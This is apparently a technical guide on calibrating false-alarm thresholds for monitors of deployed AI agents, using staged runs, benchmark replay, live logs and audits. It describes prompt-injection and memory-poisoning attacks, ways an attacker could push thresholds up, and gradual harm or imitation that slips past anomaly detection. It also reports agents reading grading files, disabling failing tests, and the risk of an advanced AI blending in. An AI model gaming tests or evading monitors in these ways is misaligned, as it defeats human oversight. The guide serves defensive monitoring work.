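A team that has not launched its agent has no live runs to calibrate on, but it can stage harmless ones. The sample-size formulas still work, but the certified false alarm rate applies only to future runs staged in the same way. Staging more runs, even ten thousand, makes the estimate more precise but doesn't show that it holds for live runs.

Staged harmless runs don't have to be realistic in every respect. To estimate the live false alarm rate, they only need to score above the threshold as often as live harmless runs do. A made-up bank with made-up customers may be good enough for this. Even a much more lifelike simulation can fail if it leaves out the few odd but harmless runs that get the highest scores.

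How much of the baseline has to be real also depends on what the monitor reads. A monitor that screens only the text returned by tools needs realistic tool outputs, whether or not an agent requested them, while one that reads the agent's reasoning needs runs by the actual agent.

### Replaying known correct tool calls

Some benchmarks include a solution to each task, in the form of a list of tool calls that completes it. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, used these lists to produce harmless tool outputs without running a language model. (This is a different Liu from the lead author of *WAInjectBench*.) For AgentDojo, the procedure is:

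1. Start the task's simulated bank, inbox or calendar in its default state, with no attack planted.
2. Execute the listed tool calls in order.
3. Record each output exactly as the agent would receive it.
4. Score each output with the monitor.

Nobody has to label the outputs. They are all benign because the environment contains no attack. AgentDojo's 97 tasks produced 339 outputs, and the 675 tasks of τ-bench, which simulates customer service at a retailer and an airline, produced 1,533.

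Replay can also label harmful outputs. Liu planted attack text wherever an outsider could have written it, repeated the same calls, and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. Searching for the attack text would have missed some injections, because AgentDojo changes line breaks when it formats outputs.

Even a small replay can expose a bad monitor. When a user changes a password in AgentDojo's bank, the tool returns the message "Password updated." PIGuard, an openly available injection detector, scored this message 1.00, the maximum. Across the fifteen detectors Liu tested, the false alarm rate on harmless outputs ranged from zero to over 90%.

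The listed calls in a replay are all correct the first time, so replay leaves out the mistakes a live agent makes. A live agent may open the wrong email, repeat a failed search or read pages the solution doesn't need. Replay also produces fewer independent units than outputs. The 339 AgentDojo outputs come from only 97 tasks, which are enough to certify a 5% limit per task but not a 1% limit.

An operator can replay calls to their own tools instead of a benchmark's. For the payments agent, they could take last month's payments, write down the calls that would have made them, and run those calls in a test copy of the payment system. The outputs would be more realistic but no longer benign by construction. A real bill may contain planted text, so somebody would have to check the bills.

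### Staging realistic tasks

To capture the agent's own detours and mistakes, the operator has to run the agent. A reasonable procedure is:

1. List the kinds of task the agent will get, and estimate the share of each from records of how staff do the work now.
2. Write many different tasks of each kind, including unusual but legitimate ones.
3. Build a test environment with the live tools, where no outsider can plant anything.
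4. Run the agent with the model and instructions it will have after launch, and let staff answer its questions as users would.
5. Run the monitor from start to finish on every run, and record the highest score.
6. Read the highest-scoring runs, in case the agent did something harmful without any attacker.

In the last step, reviewers should remove only runs that were actually harmful. If they also discard harmless runs that merely look suspicious, the threshold will be too low and the live agent will trigger too many alarms.

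Staff can also do the tasks by hand, which may be enough if the monitor scores only the finished product. For the build-pipeline agent, the operator can easily get harmless examples from employees' past code changes. But agents may write longer changes or more comments than people do, so the operator should include some of the agent's own changes.

The estimated shares matter because false alarms often concentrate in one kind of task. Suppose the payments operator stages 800 ordinary bills and 200 refunds, and 4 of the bills and 16 of the refunds raise an alarm. The overall false alarm rate is 2%. If refunds make up only 2% of live payments, the expected rate is 0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 8%, or 0.65%. If they make up 40%, it is 3.5%. An operator who is unsure of the shares can choose a threshold that keeps the false alarm rate for each kind of task below the limit, since the rate for any mixture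 of those tasks will then be below it too. This requires a large enough sample of each kind.

### The DARPA evaluations of 1998 and 1999

In 1998, computer security researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tried to generate harmless network traffic on a large scale. They were comparing intrusion detection systems for DARPA, the US military's research agency, and needed background traffic to measure the systems' false alarms. *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Lippmann, Fried and colleagues, describes two alternatives that they rejected. The first was to record a working network while attacking it, which would have exposed private information and could have damaged the network. The second was to remove the private information from recorded traffic and then insert attacks. This would have meant examining every email and file transfer, and the inserted attacks could have left telltale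 traces.

They therefore built an isolated network that imitated a small Air Force base. Programs simulated hundreds of users, such as programmers who edited and compiled code and secretaries who edited documents and sent mail. Modified software made a few computers look like thousands. They generated the text of some emails from the frequencies of words and word pairs in about 10,000 real messages. People did the jobs that were too complex to automate, such as upgrading software. The mix of services and the daily pattern of activity resembled those of real Air Force bases.

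The laboratory repeated the exercise in 1999. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *1999 DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation Dataset*, two of the three training weeks contained no attacks, so that developers could train systems to detect unusual activity. In the evaluation, most systems raised fewer than ten false alarms a day. Lippmann, Haines and colleagues cautioned in *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* that these low rates might be due to light traffic with a fairly constant composition, and they planned to check the rates on live traffic.

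John McHugh of Carnegie Mellon University thought this check should have come first. Lincoln Laboratory had shown that the simulated traffic resembled real traffic in some ways, such as the words in emails. But McHugh's *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* found no published evidence that a detector would raise as many false alarms on simulated traffic as on real traffic. Real networks carry a lot of harmless garbage, including malformed packets and sudden floods from faulty software, and the published descriptions didn't mention any in the background traffic. The volume also looked low. McHugh estimated a few tens of kilobits per second for a base with hundreds of workstations, while a university building with about 100 workstations averaged about 500 kilobits per second.

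McHugh argued that experimenters who use an artificial environment have to show that it didn't affect the result, for instance with a pilot study. Lippmann and colleagues did have one rough comparison, in which a system in use at the Air Force had false alarm rates similar to those of a simple keyword detector in the 1998 evaluation. But the systems were different, so this is weak evidence that any one system would behave the same on real and artificial traffic.

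Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, measured how far off the false alarm rates were, which McHugh had not done. They used a detector so crude that it should have been useless. It checked one byte of each packet that opened a connection, and raised an alarm if that byte had a value it had never had in training. The best version, which used the third byte of the sender's address, detected 79 of 177 attacks with 43 false alarms. That would have made it competitive with the top systems of 1999.

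It worked because the simulated training traffic contained only 29 outside addresses, so almost any new address belonged to an attacker. A real university server had connections from 24,924 addresses, and new ones kept appearing. The simulated attacks also differed from the background traffic in a counter that limits how far each packet can travel. The counter was often one lower in attack packets, probably because Lincoln Laboratory had generated the two kinds of traffic on different machines.

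When Mahoney and Chan mixed traffic from the university server into the simulation, the address detector caught no attacks. Another version, which looked at one byte of the destination port, still caught four, but its false alarms rose from 0 to 1,664. The real traffic came from a single server, so 1,664 isn't a good estimate for an Air Force base either, but the increase shows that calibrating on clean simulated traffic can lead to badly underestimating false alarms.

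To fix this, they kept the simulated attacks and added real background traffic. A team that hasn't launched its agent has no real runs, but it often has real inputs, so it can do something similar. The payments operator can stage tasks with real bills, including the badly scanned ones, and the build-pipeline operator can use real failed builds.

### Pairing each attacked page with a clean copy

Another way to avoid giveaways like the packet counter is to make the harmful and harmless examples from the same original. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, did this for 38,675 web pages, most of them with prompt injections found on live websites. They made each pair as follows:

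1. Find the injection in a page.
2. Replace names, brands and other private content with invented equivalents, keeping the layout and the facts that the user's task requires.
3. Keep a copy without the injection as the clean page.
4. Insert the original injection, word for word, to make the attacked page.
5. Convert both pages into the formats that browser agents use, which are HTML, Markdown (lightly formatted text), an accessibility tree (the page outline that screen readers use) and a screenshot.
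6. Have a language model check that the injection is present in every format of the attacked page and that the clean page looks harmless in all of them.

Both copies contain the same button labels and help text, so a detector that flags both is probably reacting to something other than the injection. If the harmless pages had come from elsewhere, a detector could have scored well by recognizing their topics or layout.

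The table gives false alarm rates on the clean pages in the test set. BrowseSafe-Guard is a small detector that Chen and colleagues trained on other pairs from the same collection. The general-purpose models received a prompt to check whether the page contained an injection.

| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 1.35% | 7.40% | 5.77% |
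| GPT-6 Astra | 14.32% | 15.10% | 13.82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, ignoring refusals | 6.53% | 8.46% | 8.77% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, counting refusals as alarms | 23.57% | 20.41% | 23.88% |

Given the same clean pages, BrowseSafe-Guard flagged more than five times as many in Markdown as in HTML, so an operator has to calibrate in the format the monitor will receive. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to answer on 25% to 30% of all test pages, so an operator also has to decide in advance what happens when a monitor gives no answer, and apply the same rule during calibration.

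BrowseSafe-Guard had an advantage over GPT-6 Astra because its training pages had gone through the same rewriting and checks as the test pages, so its false alarm rate on unedited live pages could be higher than the rate in the table. The clean pages also aren't a random sample of what a browser agent reads, since each is a copy of a page that contained an injection. The checks in step 6 then removed about 27% of the remaining entries. If some of these failed because the clean copy looked suspicious, the test set is missing the pages most likely to cause false alarms.

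Pairs are therefore better for comparing detectors, or for finding out what a detector reacts to, than for setting a threshold.

### What the 5.3% in BrowseSafe++ means

Chen and colleagues looked for injections in pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. They took all of the roughly 603,000 pages that the agent's injection classifier had flagged, plus up to 3,000 pages a day that matched one of 25 text patterns. Removing duplicates left 1,092,957 candidates. Three language models each judged every page twice, and the researchers kept pages that received at least four of six votes for containing an instruction meant to redirect an agent. This left 58,036 pages, or 5.3% of the candidates.

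This calculation leaves out nearly all the pages the agent read, so it doesn't give a base rate. The 58,036 would be about 1 in 1,700 if the agent read 100 million different pages, or about 1 in 170,000 if it read 10 billion. Either figure would still omit any injections that both the classifier and the patterns missed.

The 5.3% isn't the classifier's precision either, because the candidates include pages that only matched a text pattern. At most about 11% of the classifier's distinct alarms passed the vote, and reaching that figure would require every confirmed injection and every duplicate to have been among its alarms. If the text patterns found many of the injections instead, the share would be lower. The vote can also be wrong, and requiring five votes instead of four would have given a different percentage.

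The million or so rejected pages are harmless, but they had all looked suspicious to a classifier or matched a suspicious pattern, so they don't represent harmless pages in general. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of harmless pages, and the operator uses only those false alarms to choose a new threshold that 1% of them exceed. The new threshold will flag just 0.01% of all harmless pages, and it will probably miss many injections that the original threshold would have caught.

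### The agent-memory detector

A benign baseline can also be unreliable if its harmless runs are really failed attacks. In *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (first published June 2026), Leong studied attacks in which an agent reads a planted instruction, saves it to long-term memory, then recalls it in a later session and emails information to the attacker. Leong's detector looked for these attacks using only the number and order of the agent's tool calls.

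All 2,520 runs in the original data were under attack, so none was ordinary work. The attack succeeded in 1,919 runs, which were used as the harmful examples. In the other 601, a defense or the agent itself prevented the email, and these were used as the negative examples. The first false alarm rate came from runs like these. The detector's AUROC of 0.99 measured how well it distinguished successful attacks from failed ones.

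Leong then staged 4,160 ordinary sessions with 13 models. In a typical session, the agent had to email the team and could look up a stored meeting time. The detector flagged 41% of the sessions, exactly those in which the agent recalled a stored fact and then sent a message. The attack requires this sequence because the agent has to retrieve the attacker's address before using it, but many harmless tasks require it too.

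The 41% depends heavily on how Leong designed the sessions. The false alarm rate was 57.6% when the instructions required the agent to consult its memory and 24.7% when this was optional. It also depends on the model. Some models nearly always checked their memory and had false alarm rates of 76% to 100%, while others sent the email without looking and had no false alarms. GPT-4.1 was one of the models that didn't look, but when Leong gave it a search tool instead of exact lookup, it searched its memory before sending in 82.5% of harmless sessions. So an operator who stages tasks with one model or memory tool and launches with another could get a very different false alarm rate after launch.

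All the emails in the ordinary sessions went to the same internal address, so a check for outside recipients appeared to separate harmless sessions from attacks perfectly. Leong tested this with 200 harmless tasks that required writing to clients, suppliers or auditors. The agents sent the email in 129 of them. The recipient check necessarily flagged all 129, and even an alarm that required both an outside recipient and a recalled fact flagged 58, or 45%. Leong withdrew an earlier recommendation to use the detector as a first filter before a recipient check.

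### Tests for a manufactured baseline

Leong found both problems without live traffic by staging the right kind of harmless task. Before trusting a threshold, an operator should therefore check that the staged runs cover the situations where monitors are most likely to make errors.

| What to include | Fault it can reveal |
| --- | --- |
| Every tool, and common sequences such as recalling a fact and then sending a message | Alarms on a normal way of working |
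| Runs as long as the longest expected in live use | False alarms that accumulate over many steps |
| Timeouts, failed logins, empty search results and retries | Alarms on ordinary errors |
| New payees, outside recipients and unfamiliar websites | Alarms on anything new |
| The exact input format, including cases where the monitor fails to answer | Errors in how the monitor is connected |

The operator should also count how many tasks are distinct. One of Leong's harmless tests had 36 nominal task settings, but the program ignored most of the details that varied, so only two were distinct. In 53 of 60 runs, the agent checked its memory before sending. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is 78% to 94% if the runs are treated as 60 independent samples, but widens to 26% to 99% if they are treated as two independent settings.

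Mahoney and Chan's comparison suggests a test for repetition. Half of the outside addresses in the simulated traffic appeared within the first 0.1% of it, while new ones kept appearing in the real server's traffic. The payments operator can plot the number of different payees against the number of staged runs and compare the curve with one from the company's past payments. If the staged curve flattens much earlier, the tasks are too repetitive.

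If the operator has also staged attacks, they can test a detector that shouldn't work, as Mahoney and Chan did. The detector might use only the last digit of the account number, or the name of the computer that ran the test. If it separates harmful from harmless runs, the two groups differ in some way unrelated to harm, and the real monitor may be relying on the same difference.

A manufactured baseline that passes all these tests can still lack a kind of task that nobody thought of. Let *r* be the false alarm rate on the kinds of task that the operator staged, assuming those are realistic, and let *s* be the share of live harmless runs that are of some other kind. If *q* is the false alarm rate on those other runs, the live rate is

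(1 − *s*)*r* + *sq*

Suppose the monitor raises false alarms on 1% of benign runs for the kinds of task the operator staged, and 5% of benign live runs involve other kinds of task. The operator doesn't know the false alarm rate on those other runs, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. The overall live rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.95% to 5.95%, no matter how many more runs of the same kinds the operator stages. Records of how staff did the work give a rough idea of how many live runs will involve other kinds of task, but they don't include the new things people will ask for once they have an agent.

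## Learning a baseline from the first weeks of live activity

Live runs include tasks that nobody thought to stage. Once the agent is deployed, the operator can score every run and set the threshold at the value that 1% of scores exceed, without labeling any of the runs. This treats the runs as a benign baseline, which is reasonable only if almost all of them are harmless.

That is probably true of most agents, but an operator shouldn't infer it from completed tasks. *AgentSpy* (2026) describes a tool that runs an agent in isolation and records the system calls and network traffic of every process the agent starts. Among runs that passed all their tests, 18% included activity unrelated to the task and 7% read the files used for grading. Some of the unrelated activity may have been innocent, and these were test tasks. Still, an operator who built a baseline from every successful run would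 have included the runs that read the grading files.

### How harmful runs in the log move the threshold

Suppose the payments operator logs 100,000 runs, sets the threshold so that 1,000 of them exceed it, and every harmful run scores above every harmless one. If contamination is 0.5%, the log contains 500 harmful runs, all above the threshold, along with 500 of the 99,500 harmless runs. The false alarm rate is therefore about 0.5% instead of the intended 1%. If contamination is 2%, as in the earlier log of 1,000 runs, half of the harmful runs fall below the threshold and no harmless run raises an alarm.

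| Contamination | False alarm rate | Detection rate | Share of alarms that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 100% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 100% | 50% |
| 1% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 2% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 5% | 0% | 20% | 100% |

The operator gets 1,000 alarms in every row, so detecting contamination requires reading the alarms, not just counting them. If nearly every alarm turns out to be correct, the threshold is probably too high, and the operator should lower it until false alarms start to appear.

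Real monitors don't rank runs perfectly. Let ε be the contamination, *f* the false alarm rate, *d* the detection rate, and α the share of the whole log that exceeds the threshold. Then α = (1 − ε)*f* + ε*d*, and solving for *f* gives

*f* = (α − ε*d*)/(1 − ε)

The false alarm rate *f* is below the target α as long as harmful runs raise alarms more often than harmless ones. It is highest when the monitor gives every harmful run a low score, so that the detection rate *d* is zero. Even then, *f* is only α/(1 − ε), where ε is the share of harmful runs in the log. For a 1% target and 2% contamination, that is 1.02%. In a large log, contamination can hardly push the false alarm rate above its target, but it can greatly reduce detection.

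*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) reports a similar result in particle physics, where researchers look for rare events against an ordinary background. With 5% contamination and a 5% target false alarm rate, only about 0.9% of background events raised an alarm. The paper concludes that the method "fails safe", meaning that it doesn't lead physicists to announce false discoveries. For a payments operator, a missed theft is usually worse than a false alarm, so a threshold that is too high is the more dangerous error. An attacker who knows when the operator is collecting the baseline could send hundreds of crude injections during those weeks to push the threshold up, and the false alarm rate would still stay within its limit.

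The formula also applies only if the log affects the threshold but not the scores. Some monitors compute their scores from past activity, for instance by measuring how far a run departs from the average. Harmful runs in the log can then make similar runs look ordinary, and the false alarm rate can also exceed the target. A language model with a fixed prompt doesn't have this problem, because its scores don't depend on the log.

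### Estimating how much of the log is harmful

An operator who knew the contamination could correct for it. Perini, Bürkner and Klami (2023), in *Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, propose a way to estimate it without labels. Applied to an agent's log, it would work like this:

1. Score every run with several different anomaly detectors. With ten detectors, each run becomes a point in a ten-dimensional space.
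2. Fit a mixture model, which describes the points as a set of bell-shaped clusters and estimates the share of runs in each.
3. Order the clusters from most to least extreme, preferring those with high average scores and little spread.
4. Estimate the probability that the most extreme cluster is anomalous, then the probability that the next one is too if the first is, and so on.
5. Combine these probabilities with the cluster sizes to get a probability distribution for the contamination.

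Suppose the two most extreme clusters hold 0.4% and 1.1% of the runs. If there is a 10% chance that neither is anomalous, a 60% chance that only the first is, and a 30% chance that both are, the average estimate is 0.6 × 0.4% + 0.3 × 1.5%, or 0.69%. For step 4, the operator has to guess how likely it is that the log contains no anomalies and how likely it is that more than 15% of it is anomalous. Both probabilities default to 1%.

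Perini and colleagues tested the method on 20 standard benchmark datasets and two from wind turbines with icing blades. The average estimate was off by 2.6 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for the best of 21 alternatives. That is good for a method with no labels, but not accurate enough to correct a 1% threshold. The error may be smaller on logs with very little contamination, but even half of it would exceed the target. The probability distributions were more useful, because their stated probabilities were never more than 10 points off.

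The method assumes that each cluster is either entirely normal or entirely anomalous. If the payments agent makes a few dozen legitimate refunds to foreign accounts, they could form an extreme cluster and count as contamination. A successful injection that produces an ordinary-looking transfer would fall into a normal cluster. If 1 run in 10,000 is harmful, a log of 10,000 runs contains about one, which can't form a cluster. The method measures how much of the log is unusual, so the operator still needs reviewers to find out how much is harmful.

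An operator with a few verified harmless runs can test whether the rest of the log looks like them. In simulations reported in *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025), the best such tests almost always detected contamination with as few as 20 clean examples. With so few examples, a test that only compares ranks can't detect very low contamination. On average, about 5% of harmless runs score above the highest of 20 clean ones, but that share has a standard deviation of almost 5 percentage points, which would hide an extra 0.5% from harmful runs.

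### Cleaning the log

The simplest way to clean a log is to delete its highest scores. Some of those scores come from harmless runs, so deleting them makes the threshold too low. Calibrating only on runs that raised no alarm has the same effect.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, tested an alternative called Label-Trim. Reviewers label the highest-scoring examples, and the operator deletes only the harmful ones from the reference set. The next table gives average results on six image datasets with a 1% target for false alarms. Detection is relative to a perfectly clean reference set, so 51% means the monitor caught about half as many outliers as it would have with one.

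| Method | False alarms at 1% contamination | False alarms at 5% contamination | Relative detection at 1% | Relative detection at 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use the data as they are | 0.8% | 0.4% | 86% | 51% |
| Delete the highest scores | 1.7% | 3.6% | 142% | 212% |
| Label the top 50, delete the outliers | 1.0% | 0.8% | 100% | 91% |
| Label 50 at random, keep only the clean ones | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

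Deleting the highest scores exceeded the 1% false-alarm target, even though the researchers gave that method the true number of outliers, which an operator wouldn't know. It detected more outliers only because its threshold was too low. Labeling 50 random examples produced no alarms, because a 1% target requires at least 99 clean examples, even for a guarantee that holds only on average. Labeling the 50 highest-scoring examples instead worked almost as well as having clean data.

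The researchers had contaminated the detector's training data to the same degree, but false alarms stayed below the target when they used the data unchanged. So contaminated training data don't always raise the false alarm rate, at least when no adversary has chosen the outliers.

Suppose the payments agent's log contains 10,000 runs, 2% of them harmful, and the monitor scores every harmful run above every benign one. A threshold set to flag 1% of this log catches 100 of the 200 harmful runs. Reviewers label those 100 runs, which takes about 25 hours at 15 minutes each, and find that all are harmful. The operator deletes them and resets the threshold to flag 1% of the remaining 9,900 runs, which is 99 runs. Those are all harmful too, so the new threshold catches 199 of the 200.

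Label-Trim's theoretical guarantee requires the number of labels to be at most the target rate times one more than the number of runs. With a 1% target, using 50 labels requires a log of at least 4,999 runs. Bashari and colleagues found that larger numbers of labels still worked in one experiment. All their experiments used correct labels, though, and a reviewer who mistakes a harmful run for a harmless one leaves it in the baseline.

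*Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) proposes a method that needs neither labels nor an estimate of how much of the data is anomalous. It trains an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each example and reconstructs it, and tracks early in training how closely each reconstruction matches the original. Anomalies tend to end up in sparse regions, and the method deletes every example it flags as a likely anomaly. This can improve the data used to train a monitor, but some of the deleted examples may be unusual harmless runs, so an operator shouldn't set the threshold on the cleaned data without checking what was deleted.

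A more cautious approach is to use the unlabelled log only for training and set thresholds with a small labelled set. Estievenart, Patra and Ben Taieb (2025), in *Risk-Based Thresholding for Reliable Anomaly Detection in Concentrated Solar Power Plants*, do this with infrared images of solar receivers. They assume that the unlabelled images are mostly normal, and they use labelled images to choose two thresholds. Images that score below the lower threshold count as normal, those above the upper one count as anomalous, and an expert examines the rest. If no pair of thresholds passes the statistical test, an expert examines every image. Having people review every run is also a sensible default for a new agent, provided it does few enough runs for them to read.

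### Starting small

An operator can keep the first weeks manageable by limiting how much the agent does. The following plan for the payments agent uses the alarm budget of 51 reviews a day and invented payment limits.

| Stage | Runs per day | What reviewers read each day | What the agent may do | Monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Days 1 to 6 | 50 | All 50 runs | Prepare payments for a person to send | Scores only |
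| Weeks 2 to 4 | 500 | The 25 highest-scoring runs and 25 others at random | Pay known suppliers up to $500 | Scores only |
| From week 5 | 5,000 | About 40 alarms and 11 other runs at random | Pay anyone up to $5,000 | Alarms hold the payment |

The first stage gives the operator 300 labelled runs. If all 300 are harmless and independent, they are just enough to certify a 1% limit for tasks like the first week's. New users often begin with easy requests, so the operator still needs the later stages.

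In the first two stages the monitor runs in shadow, meaning it scores live activity but nobody acts on its alarms. Reviewers still act on harm they find in the runs they read. Shadow running gives better calibration data than live alarms. When an alarm stops a run after the fifth step, the remaining steps are never scored, so the recorded maximum can be too low. If the agent tries another approach after an alarm, the run differs from what an unmonitored agent would have produced.

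A shadow monitor doesn't stop anything, so the agent shouldn't be able to do much damage on its own. The build-pipeline agent could propose changes without merging them, and the browser agent could fill in forms without submitting them. But these restrictions also change the runs. An agent that only prepares payments never encounters a bank's confirmation page or a failed transfer. When the operator lifts a restriction, the newly allowed steps have no baseline yet, so reviewers should examine a larger share of the runs that include them.

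The operator should decide in advance when to revise the threshold and what evidence would justify moving to the next stage. An operator who revises it whenever the alarms become annoying will mostly raise it, often after a chance cluster of false alarms. Each revision is also another chance to certify a bad threshold. If the total risk of doing so is capped at 5% and split evenly across four planned revisions, each is allowed 1.25%, which raises the minimum number of harmless runs needed to certify a 1% false-alarm limit from 299 to 437.

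### Random audits

Once alarms go live, reviewers spend their time on them, so the labels all come from runs that raised an alarm. Suppose the payments monitor raises 1,000 alarms in 100,000 runs, and reviewers find that 900 were false and 100 correct. The harmless and harmful runs in this labelled set both have an alarm rate of 100%, so the set is useless as a baseline and makes the monitor's detection rate look perfect.

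Reviewers can correct this by reading a random sample of the other 99,000 runs. If they read 500, each one represents 198 runs. Say that 499 are harmless and one is harmful. The operator then estimates:

- harmless runs: 900 + 499 × 198 = 99,702, of which 900 raised an alarm, for a false alarm rate of 0.90%
- harmful runs: 100 + 198 = 298, of which 100 raised an alarm, for a detection rate of 34%

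To lower the false alarm rate to 0.5%, the operator raises the threshold until only 499 of the 900 false alarms still exceed it.

The audit hardly affects the estimated false alarm rate. An operator who assumed that all 99,000 runs were harmless would also have calculated 0.90%. The audit matters much more for the estimated detection rate, but because it found only one harmful run in 500, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 8% to 95%. At 11 audited runs a day, a sample of 500 takes more than six weeks. Reviewers can use their time better by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where harmful runs are probably more common. They have to fix the sampling rates beforehand and weight each run by the inverse of its sampling rate, so a run from a group sampled at 1 in 20 counts as 20.

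If the operator calibrates only on runs that raised no alarm, the false alarm rate rises with each recalibration. With a 1% target and monthly recalibration, it reaches 1 − 0.99^12, or 11.4%, after 12 calibrations. Keeping the false alarms in the baseline prevents this.

### Salesforce's monitor for Agentforce

Salesforce has described learning baselines on a much larger scale. In a conference talk, *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, Rittinghouse and Huang (2026) explained how their team monitors Agentforce, a platform where customers build their own agents. The monitor reduces about 1.8 million prompts a day to fewer than 30 alerts without reading what customers wrote.

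A third party's summary of the transcript, also titled *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, gives the details. The platform has more than 12,000 different agents active each day across 55,000 customer organizations. The monitor keeps separate baselines for the user, the agent and the organization, and updates them daily. It measures features such as how often a session calls the database, how much of the data it reads, and whether it touches fields that agents rarely use. It then calculates how many standard deviations the session is from normal. The team found that agents are easier to profile than people because their behavior is more constrained. They stopped measuring query complexity because the agents write the queries, and complexity mostly reflected the agent's design.

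Each new agent produces noisy alerts for about its first 14 days. The speakers recommended warning analysts about this so that they don't lose trust in the monitor. A platform this size always has some new agents. If the average agent lasted a year, about 460 of the 12,000 would be in their first 14 days at any time.

Fewer than 30 alerts for 1.8 million prompts is less than 1 alert per 60,000 prompts. The summary calls this a signal-to-noise ratio, but calculating one requires knowing how many alerts were correct, and the team was still setting up a way to record that. Like OpenAI's alert count, the alert rate shows that false alarms are rare but doesn't measure how many incidents the monitor missed. The speakers also advised tuning the detection logic to the desired number of alerts, so the low alert count may partly reflect how many alerts the team wanted to investigate.

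At the time of the talk, the monitor scored sessions in batches, with a delay of 12 to 24 hours. Salesforce planned to let it stop sessions automatically, but only after a red team (people who play the attacker) had launched attacks and Salesforce had tuned the monitor to catch them. This exercise can measure how well the monitor detects attacks, at least those the red team thinks of.

### Learning periods in security products

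Security products that profile normal behavior usually have a learning period. Microsoft's *Create Defender for Cloud Apps anomaly detection policies* gives a learning period of seven days for Defender for Cloud Apps, which watches how people use cloud software. Red Canary's *Why am I not seeing alerts for my Defender for Identity alert* gives 30 days for Defender for Identity, which watches a company's login systems. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* offers advice specifically for AI agents.

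| Product or guidance | Learning period | What happens in the meantime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defender for Cloud Apps | 7 days | The product holds back some alerts, including all those for new locations |
| Defender for Identity | 30 days | Some alerts wait for the period to end |
| Agentforce monitor | About 14 days per agent | Alerts are noisy |
| AWS guidance for agents | 2 to 4 weeks per agent | The operator collects measurements |

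Holding back alerts during the learning period protects analysts from noise but can let an attacker work unnoticed. Microsoft Defender for Identity lets customers lower the threshold for certain alerts, which makes the product raise them immediately instead of waiting for the learning period to end. A test mode does this for all adjustable alerts, for up to 60 days. An operator of an AI agent could do the same during the restricted stages, when runs are few enough that people can review the extra alarms.

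None of these periods corresponds to a fixed number of runs. A build-pipeline agent that does five runs a day produces 70 in two weeks, enough to certify a 5% limit if all are harmless, but not a 1% limit. The payments agent does 5,000 runs a day and reaches the 299 needed for a 1% limit in under an hour and a half, but those runs won't include the end of the month, when salaries and rent are due. The learning period therefore has to be long enough both to collect the runs and to cover normal business cycles. The published periods are useful as rough minimums, but completing one doesn't show that the false alarm rate is known.

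AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* also warns against applying one baseline to every agent, because a generic threshold would either raise too many alarms or miss too much. It recommends tracking outgoing emails for a customer-support agent and executed commands for a coding agent.

### Harm that was there from the start

If the build-pipeline agent has been disabling failing tests since its first day, a monitor that looks for departures from normal won't flag that behavior. Removing runs with unusual scores from the log doesn't help, because these runs get ordinary scores. A longer learning period may make the problem worse by adding more examples of the same behavior.

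Deliberate imitation is even harder to handle. In interviews for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI systems that have escaped human control, experts generally favored anomaly detection as the best way to find threats nobody has seen before, but one warned that a sufficiently advanced AI could blend into normal activity. The interviews also suggested that in cybersecurity, human-written signatures of known threats have worked better than general anomaly detection.

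An operator can combine a learned baseline with a few fixed rules, such as raising an alarm whenever the agent disables a test or changes its own permissions. These rules work from the first day and don't depend on what is common in the log, but they can't catch behavior nobody anticipated, so the learned baseline is still useful. Reviewers who read random early runs should judge them against what the agent was allowed to do. If they only look for runs that stand out, they will miss bad behavior that is common in the early runs, as the monitor does.

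### Gradual change

Normal behavior changes over time, so operators often use a rolling baseline that covers only recent activity. AWS warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as abnormal. It suggests a weekly window for agents that developers are still changing and a monthly or longer one for stable agents.

A monitor with a rolling baseline can also miss harm that grows slowly. Suppose an agent reads 100 customer records a day, and the monitor raises an alarm when a day's total is more than 30% above the average of the previous 30 days. If the total grows by 1% a day, it is never more than about 16% above that average, so ignoring random variation, the alarm never goes off. After a year, the agent is reading almost 3,800 records a day. With a baseline frozen before the growth began, the monitor would have raised an alarm on day 27.

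The operator can use the rolling baseline for daily alarms and keep the frozen one for a monthly comparison. If the two differ, somebody has to explain why before the rolling baseline replaces the frozen one. If the explanation is that the company has gained customers, for example, records per customer should be stable. This monthly check takes much less work than reviewing the daily alarms that a frozen baseline would eventually produce. Keeping the original runs as well as their scores lets reviewers compare old and new examples side by side.

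### A new model or a new tool

A baseline can go out of date as soon as the model, its tools, its instructions or the monitor changes. When Leong gave GPT-4.1 a different memory tool, for example, a detector that had flagged hardly any of its harmless sessions would have started flagging most of them. A change can also reduce the number of alarms. If a new model writes less about its reasoning, a monitor that reads the reasoning may give all runs lower scores, and nobody may notice that detection has dropped too.

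The operator should therefore recheck the threshold with every such change. Before switching to a new version of the agent, they can run it on a few hundred recent tasks in a test environment and compare its scores with the old version's scores on the same tasks. After the switch, they can start by sending it a small share of the live work, with the tighter permissions and extra reviews used in the early stages. If only the monitor has changed, the recheck takes much less work, because the new monitor can score the old runs without rerunning the agent.

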